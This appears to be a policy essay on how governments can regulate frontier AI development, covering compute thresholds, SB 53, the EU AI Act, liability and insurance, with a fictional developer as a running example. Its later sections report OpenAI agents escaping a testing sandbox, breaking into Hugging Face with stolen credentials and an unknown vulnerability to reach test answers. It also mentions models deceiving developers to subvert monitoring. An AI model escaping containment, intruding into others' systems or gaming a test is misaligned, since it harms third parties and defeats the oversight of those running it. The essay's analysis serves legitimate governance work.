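# How governments can regulate the development of frontier AI

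## How frontier models are built and where law can apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A single general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software, summarising medical research and helping with chemistry homework. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers.

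A government can regulate how people use a frontier model or how its developer builds it. Application rules, such as bans on sexual deepfakes and biased hiring tools, take effect when someone puts AI to a particular use or when that use hurts someone. Development rules take effect when a company builds, tests, secures or internally uses a model, whatever anyone later does with it. Application rules came first and are still far more common. California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, in September 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described it as the first of its kind. The law put duties on the developers of models, while other bills had aimed at "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers.

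### From chips to customers

Companies develop frontier models in stages, and a law can regulate something different at each stage. Suppose Larch, a fictional company in San Francisco with a few billion dollars in annual revenue, sets out to build a model called Larch-4 and sell access to it in the United States and Europe.

Larch first needs chips, and it will probably rent them. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Larch also needs data. Its staff and contractors collect text, images and code, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and sometimes material that contains dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can estimate the chips from power figures and financial filings, but they see very little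 of the data. A law could regulate the purchase or rental of chips. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation for two Washington policy institutes in 2023, suggested "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies to identify anyone renting very large amounts of computing power and ask what it was for. For data, the EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

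Pretraining comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

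The usual measure of such a run is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into the model. It is a count and not a speed, as kilometres are not kilometres per hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted it into money this way:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

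Suppose training Larch-4 takes 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A suitable chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second and might average 30% of that during training. Larch would then need roughly 185 million chip-hours, or about eleven weeks on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $370 million.

Legislators like training compute thresholds because compute tracks capability fairly well, is easy to define, and lets them exempt small companies. Larch also knows early how much compute it will use, because large runs require a developer to allocate chips in advance, according to the Commission's guidelines (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). So Larch must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Larch-4 will cross the AI Act's compute threshold. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025),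 Larch becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts the run. Larch need not tell the public at either point that Larch-4 exists.

The measure has weaknesses. Toner and Fist warned that new methods might need less compute, and that developers might count their compute in ways that keep them under a threshold, much as people split bank transfers to stay under a reporting limit. More of the recent progress has also come from training after the initial run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

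That later training turns the raw model into a useful one. Larch's staff fine-tune it on examples from a particular field, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the compute used for this training toward the total, so Larch cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into two phases.

Between rounds of training, Larch tests the model. Some tests measure ordinary skills, and others check whether the model could help make a weapon, break into a network or evade its developer's control. Outsiders learn the results if Larch publishes them. A law can require the tests, specify who runs them or require Larch to disclose the results, but results from before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Under SB 53, giving an outside evaluator access to the model does not count as deploying it, so Larch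 can bring in testers without triggering the duties that apply at release.

The company then deploys Larch-4 internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and they may let it read the company's code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. AI research is a growing part of this work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

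Outsiders see this stage least. User complaints, press coverage and rivals' tests provide information about a product on sale, but a regulator learns about internal use mostly from what Larch chooses or is required to disclose. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to product law, in which duties begin when goods reach the market. SB 53, however, requires Larch to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Whether the AI Act covers internal use remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. Under that reading, which does not bind the courts, it seems unclear whether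 a model used only to do research is covered. Developers also have little guidance on what to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

Larch can release Larch-4 in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through an app or an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It can then watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes Larch-4 an open-weight model that anyone can download, alter and run. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would achieve little, because people would still have copies.

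Both kinds of release are public events, which makes them convenient points for the law to apply. SB 53 requires Larch to publish a report on the model, with summaries of its risk assessments, by release day. The AI Act's duties fall only on companies that place a model on the EU market, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that they cover the model's life from the start of pretraining.

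Finally, other businesses build on Larch-4. A medical supplier turns it into a diagnostic assistant, and a recruiter makes it into a tool for ranking applicants. Somebody else uses it to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. Application rules cover these uses and the injuries that result, and they apply first to the supplier, the recruiter and the person who made the pictures. Larch may know little about these uses, but the AI Act requires it to tell businesses that build on the model about the model's capabilities and limits, so that they can meet their own obligations.

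### Acting before harm or after it

Application rules and development rules can both operate before anyone gets hurt or afterwards. For Larch-4 the combinations look like this:

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Application rule | A health regulator reviews the diagnostic assistant before hospitals may use it | A patient sues over a wrong diagnosis |
| Development rule | Larch publishes a safety framework, its written plan for managing severe risks, and secures the unreleased weights | Larch reports a fatal loss of control over the model to California |

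Rules that apply before any harm occurs impose costs on every developer, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone. Rules that apply afterwards cost little until something goes wrong, but they need a victim who can prove what happened and a company that can pay. It is risky to assume both for the events SB 53 calls catastrophic, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Some rules fall between these two types. Under SB 53, Larch would have to report a model that deceived the company to subvert its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode materially raised catastrophic risk, even if nobody was harmed.

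### Who builds frontier models, and where

Few companies can afford to build frontier models. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training runs each cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Final runs took 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A law that covers only the final runs of released models would therefore miss most of the computing that goes into development.

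Spending has since grown far beyond those sums. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are middle estimates with wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

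Revenue is even more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to account for most of the frontier market, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

So a development rule can affect most frontier development while binding only a handful of companies. A rule on everyone who buys AI chips in bulk would be much less targeted, since most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other work, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues.

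Geography matters for the same reason. A jurisdiction is the territory and people over which a government can make and enforce law. For frontier AI, it may be a US state, a country, or the EU, whose member countries make some of their laws jointly. Several of the leading developers are headquartered in California, which gives the state's legislature unusual influence. Larch must follow California law because it works there and EU law because it sells there. It must also follow US federal law and the law of any other country where it does business.

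### The case for and against governing development

Supporters of regulating development start from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a 2023 white paper, argues that capabilities often appear or improve suddenly and that a developer may miss them without intensive testing. Later experience in cybersecurity fits this argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had observed since it began testing. Such jumps are not necessarily surprises, but they leave legislators little time to write rules for each new use.

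A model's weights could also be stolen. Training Larch-4 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and running it costs far less, so anyone who stole the weights would get the capability without paying to train the model. The theft could happen before the model has any customers, when nobody is using it in a way that an application rule could govern.

Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform developers use to share models. No customer was involved in the incident.

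The last main argument is that capabilities spread quickly. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. Developers of closed models can monitor users and cut them off, but the safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. This favours acting before release. It also means that a rule on frontier developers may delay the spread of a capability by only months unless it also binds the companies just behind them.

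But the same model also has many harmless uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, lists possible benefits in agriculture, education, medicine, transport and other fields. A rule that delays Larch-4 or makes it more expensive burdens all of these uses, whereas a ban on a harmful use mainly burdens people who want to do harm. Even a dangerous capability can be useful. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July attack, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

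Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older tools such as search engines already allow. They also stress context, since the same tool can pose different risks in different settings. The emphasis on context is persuasive for hiring tools and deepfakes, where the harm lies in how someone uses an ordinary capability. Toner and Fist add that discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from the most advanced models. But the emphasis on context is much less persuasive for stolen weights or a test that ends in a real break-in, because the harm can occur before the model has any lawful user whose context a regulator could examine.

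## What rules on deepfakes, discrimination, healthcare and liability can reach

An application rule can still change how a developer builds a model. A company that expects fines or lawsuits over a product may retrain the underlying model. How much the rule affects development depends on who bears the legal duty and what triggers it.

### Deepfakes

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The new text of the AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), says nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever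 is higher.

The ban binds the companies that supply these systems as well as the people who use them. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) says that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. If Larch-4 can produce images, Larch could block suspicious requests, scan the pictures before users see them, fine-tune the model to refuse, or remove sexual images from its training data, though only the last two change the model. It is unclear which of these will count as adequate, because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports.

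So this application rule can affect how a model is trained, but only for one ability. It gives Larch no reason to test whether the model can break into a network, or to protect the model's weights from theft. It is also hard to enforce against small operators, who can run an open-weight image model on their own servers without the cooperation of the company that trained it. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

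American federal law applies later, when an image is published. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act places no duties on the developers of the models used to make such images.

### Discrimination

Discrimination law mostly binds whoever makes a decision about a person. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 2023, an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

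impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the recruiter's tool built on Larch-4 advances 50% of men and 30% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.6 for women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The recruiter could raise the ratio by rewriting its prompt, moving the cut-off score or withholding some information from the model, and Larch might never hear about the audit.

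The original version of Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers as well as deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about matters such as a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had trained the system on and how they had tested it for bias. If Larch sold a hiring tool, it would have had to meet these requirements itself. If it sold only general access to Larch-4, the law would more obviously have applied to the recruiter who turned the model into a hiring tool.

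Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. After businesses complained about the cost of compliance, legislators postponed its start and later narrowed it. Even the original version didn't cover the security of model weights or what a model could do inside the developer's own network.

### Healthcare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use, which the agency infers from evidence such as labels and advertising. If the medical supplier sells its Larch-4 assistant as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, the supplier is the manufacturer and must show that the product is safe and effective for that purpose, or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Larch does not become a device manufacturer just because a doctor asks Larch-4 about a rash.

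The review can still influence Larch through Larch's contracts. A supplier whose evidence covers one version of the model cannot accept an unannounced update, so it will want Larch to keep that version available. The FDA also lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance if they explain how they will test each one. Larch might run extra medical tests to win this business, or it might decide that hospitals are a small market and refuse.

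States regulate who may give medical advice. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional, and professionals there may not let AI make treatment decisions on its own. California's AB 489 bars developers and deployers from letting an AI system imply that its advice comes from a licensed clinician. To comply, Larch might fine-tune the model to say that it is not a doctor, though an instruction at the start of each conversation might be enough.

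Medical testing is probably the most demanding testing required by any rule on AI applications, but it measures only whether a product works for its stated purpose. A diagnostic assistant could pass every accuracy test even if its underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

### How liability reaches developers

Liability can cover uses of AI that legislators did not foresee. Under tort law, injured people can sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury, which can include the company that trained the model. The usual claim is negligence, for which the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

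A company that creates a risk of physical injury generally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers, including strangers. Courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak recover income they lost when residents moved away. Shops that lost sales because Larch-4 disabled a payment network could face the same obstacle.

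To decide whether a company breached its duty, American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

The harm must also be foreseeable. The injured person has to show only that Larch could have predicted harm of the same general kind, not the exact sequence of events. Douglas argues in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that foreseeability and causation are both difficult to apply to AI, because models are opaque and fail in unpredictable ways. Foreseeability should get easier to prove as incidents accumulate. But the requirement gives a company a reason not to look too hard for problems, since its own test results could become evidence against it.

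Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and that the two are connected closely enough for a court to hold the company responsible. Suppose a terrorist uses Larch-4 to help make a pathogen. Larch might avoid liability by arguing that the same instructions were available elsewhere, that the terrorist also used two rival models, or that the terrorist's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

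Product liability is an alternative that focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. An injured person can claim that the product had a defective design or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Whether AI software counts as a product is unsettled in much of the United States. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a bill that would make developers liable under federal law for defective design and failure to warn. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a state bill that designates frontier models as products. Under that bill, whether a model was defective would depend partly on the adequacy of the developer's safety protocols and pre-deployment testing. This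 would connect liability to development more directly than any of the laws above.

Lawsuits may already influence safeguards. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the next month. It was also under pressure from journalists and regulators, so the suit's effect is hard to isolate.

The EU has gone further than the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Larch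 would then have to rebut the presumption, which gives it a good reason to test thoroughly and keep the records.

The directive has large gaps, though. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, with exclusions for professional property and data, but companies cannot claim. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European legislator Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. The debate now includes harm during testing, before a company sells anything.

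### Why a company discounts the largest harms

Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it has. Here is an illustrative example, with invented numbers. Suppose Larch is worth $50 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance that Larch-4 causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would reduce that chance to 0.5%. If Larch has to pay whenever the catastrophe happens, up to everything it owns, the expected gains are:

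society's gain = 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year

Larch's gain = 0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million a year

Society would gain five times what the precaution costs, but Larch would lose $750 million a year by adopting it, so Larch declines. Declining is plainly negligent under the Hand test, but a court would rule on it only after the catastrophe, and Larch could pay only a twentieth of the damage.

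Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that once a potential harm exceeds what a company can pay, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets. A harm of $10 trillion would cost Larch no more than one of $50 billion. Real executives have other reasons to avoid catastrophes, including their consciences, reputations and own safety. But a competitor that ignores those reasons could spend the $1 billion on more chips.

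### The proposed remedies

The first remedy, strict liability, makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would extend it to catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Victims would no longer have the difficult job of proving which precaution Larch should have taken. But the calculation in the example above would not change, because it already assumes that Larch pays regardless of fault.

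A negligence rule could give Larch a slightly stronger incentive. If courts reliably identified the missing precaution, Larch could avoid all liability by adopting it. That would save it 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, which is still only half of what the precaution costs.

The second remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to cover part of the loss would want to inspect Larch's safety practices and charge more if they were poor. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, stress that insurance probably will not work without liability. If nobody can win a claim against Larch, its insurer has little to pay, and so has little reason to care about Larch's safety practices.

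In the example, Larch would need $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion before the precaution broke even. By comparison, American nuclear operators, which must carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident under the Price-Anderson Act, have only roughly $16 billion available in total. Insurers are also retreating from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that frontier companies set up a mutual insurer, which would put their own money at stake and enforce standards on its members. This could produce better incident reviews and shared safety research, but the combined assets of a few developers might still not cover the largest losses.

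The third remedy, punitive damages, makes the company pay more than the harm it caused. The law professor Gabriel Weil has developed the best-known version for AI. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he agrees that existing tort law does not adequately deter uninsurable catastrophes but argues that courts or legislators could adapt it to punish near misses. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well.

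Suppose Larch also has a 20% yearly chance of a near miss, and the same precaution reduces this to 10%. A $10 billion penalty for each near miss would make the precaution worth another $1 billion a year. The remedies then compare as follows:

| Rule | Larch's yearly saving from the $1 billion precaution | Does Larch adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with reliable courts | $500 million | No |
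| Strict liability | $250 million | No |
| Strict liability with $150 billion of accurately priced insurance | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| Strict liability with a $10 billion penalty per near miss | $1.25 billion | Yes |

Punitive damages look best here because Larch can afford to pay them. But that result holds only if near misses are fairly common and the precaution reduces them along with the risk of catastrophe. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if they are unlikely to produce warning shots. He has also conceded in an online discussion that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore base the award heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, which a jury would find very hard to estimate.

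American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. A $10 billion award for a $10 million harm would be a thousand times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, so such an award might survive, but a developer would certainly appeal.

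These remedies can work together. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some applications and broader punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms as a backstop that gives force to a developer's other obligations. That role seems more realistic than relying on liability alone. Liability also cannot do much about racing between developers. Weil argues in a blog post that if Larch's progress frightens its rivals into cutting corners, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make Larch pay for the harm they cause.

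### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of all these rules. OpenAI was running its agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

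None of the application rules above covers this, because the agents did not make a sexual image, reject a job applicant or diagnose a patient. The EU's product liability rules would not apply either, since the main victim was a company and OpenAI had not placed the agents on the market.

Hugging Face could try a negligence claim, but its losses may be mostly financial and small compared with what might have happened. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when nobody told the agents to attack. Employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but software is not an employee. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law needs to change before AI companies will be held liable for what their systems do.

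Members of Congress have begun to propose such changes. On 30 September a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

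The most ambitious version is in the SAFE AI Act, a broad bill on frontier development whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This rule closely fits the July break-in, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that it never intended the attack. However, the rule would not solve the problem of harms too large for a developer to pay for. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

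### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under existing law in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

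One of the suit's two legal theories relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. This theory reaches development through the company's public statements, so it would be harder to use against a developer that promised less.

The other theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights a community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. According to Boone, Bonta argues that OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. This theory is more important for governing development because a state can bring a nuisance claim without proving a sale or a misleading promise, or finding an individual victim.

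The nuisance claim is also the less certain of the two. A California appeals court accepted one against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson in 2021. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company, however serious, did not interfere with a public right. Its spokesperson has said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

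The penalties may matter less than the court orders. Xinhua reports that California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be very different if the court instead counted, for example, each misleading communication as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But an order to abate the nuisance could require OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors models in testing, which would give Bonta something close to a development rule through a law about harm.

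### The case for regulating only uses

Many experts think governments should stop at application rules and ordinary liability. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, argued this in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An engineer can make a blender safer, but can't guarantee that nobody will use a motor dangerously. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, and that regulating the underlying technology would mainly burden people who build useful things.

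The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more technical version of this argument the same year. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a phishing attack. That information lies outside the model, so they argue that most defences, such as email filters, belong there too. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

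Some legislators would shift responsibility further towards users. Senator Lummis' *RISE Act* would give developers conditional immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. In return, developers would have to publish information about their models, and they could still face claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. There is some logic to this immunity, because a doctor who knows the patient is often better placed than Larch to catch a wrong diagnosis. But the immunity would also weaken Larch's incentive to get the diagnosis right.

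The argument for regulating only use is strong for deliberate misuse, since Larch cannot know what a user intends, and a model that refused every request with a possible bad use would be nearly useless. But Ng's comparison with a motor fails for the July incident, because the agents left their sandbox and broke into another organisation's systems, which a motor cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context does not help much either, because there was no outside user whose intentions mattered. OpenAI chose the test, built the sandbox and monitored the agents, so it was the organisation best placed to prevent the attack.

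Defenders of use-only regulation can rightly point out that courts handled hacking, negligence and nuisance long before frontier AI, and that California sued without any statute about how to train or test a model. But Bonta filed the suit almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, and the case could take years. Even if he wins, a judge will have set safety requirements for only one company, and every other frontier developer will be free to keep following weaker ones until somebody sues it too.

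## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law that binds every frontier developer has to define what a frontier developer is. Legislators usually do this with a threshold, a number above which a company or model is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks rise gradually while a threshold creates a sudden boundary, and that legislators have to base that boundary on something they can measure. So every threshold misses some dangerous models and burdens some harmless ones.

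| Test | Who measures it | What it can miss | What it can catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; its cloud company could check | Small, efficient models | Large models that newer ones have overtaken |
| Training cost | The developer, at market prices | Cheap copies of expensive models | Expensive models that turned out badly |
| Company revenue | The company's accountants | Rich laboratories with nothing on sale yet | Big companies that only dabble in AI |
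| Research spending | The accountants, once someone defines AI research | Small developers of dangerous models | Big spenders with weak models |
| Measured capability | The developer or government testers | Abilities that the tests fail to draw out | Models that do well only on tests |
| Designation | An official | Models the official knows too little about | Models an overcautious official picks |

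The tests also differ in when a developer can know the result. Larch can estimate its training compute before it starts training Larch-4, but it has to train the model to learn what it can do, and release it to learn how many people use it. It also matters whether outsiders can check the result. New York City let employers decide whether its law on hiring tools covered them, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies may not comply with such laws.

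### The thresholds now in law

The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which puts the model in the Act's stricter category, models with "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

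California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's main one. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

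New York and Illinois have adopted the same two numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies them to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains both numbers in its engrossed version, which predates the signing. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on the same day as New York's, though many duties begin only in 2028.

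| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Revenue test for heavier duties | Can officials add a smaller model? | How the threshold changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | None | Yes | The Commission can amend it |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | No | New legislation, after yearly advice due from January 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | No | New legislation, after yearly advice from January 2028 |
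| Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | No | New legislation, after yearly advice from January 2029 |

Larch, with its 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and a few billion dollars in revenue, meets every test here. If it had instead raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing, it would still be a frontier developer in the three states, but not a large one. It would not have to publish a safety framework, even though its model would be just as dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that tests of company size could cover big firms that are merely exploring AI. This is less likely under these state laws, because a carmaker with huge revenues has no duties until it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP.

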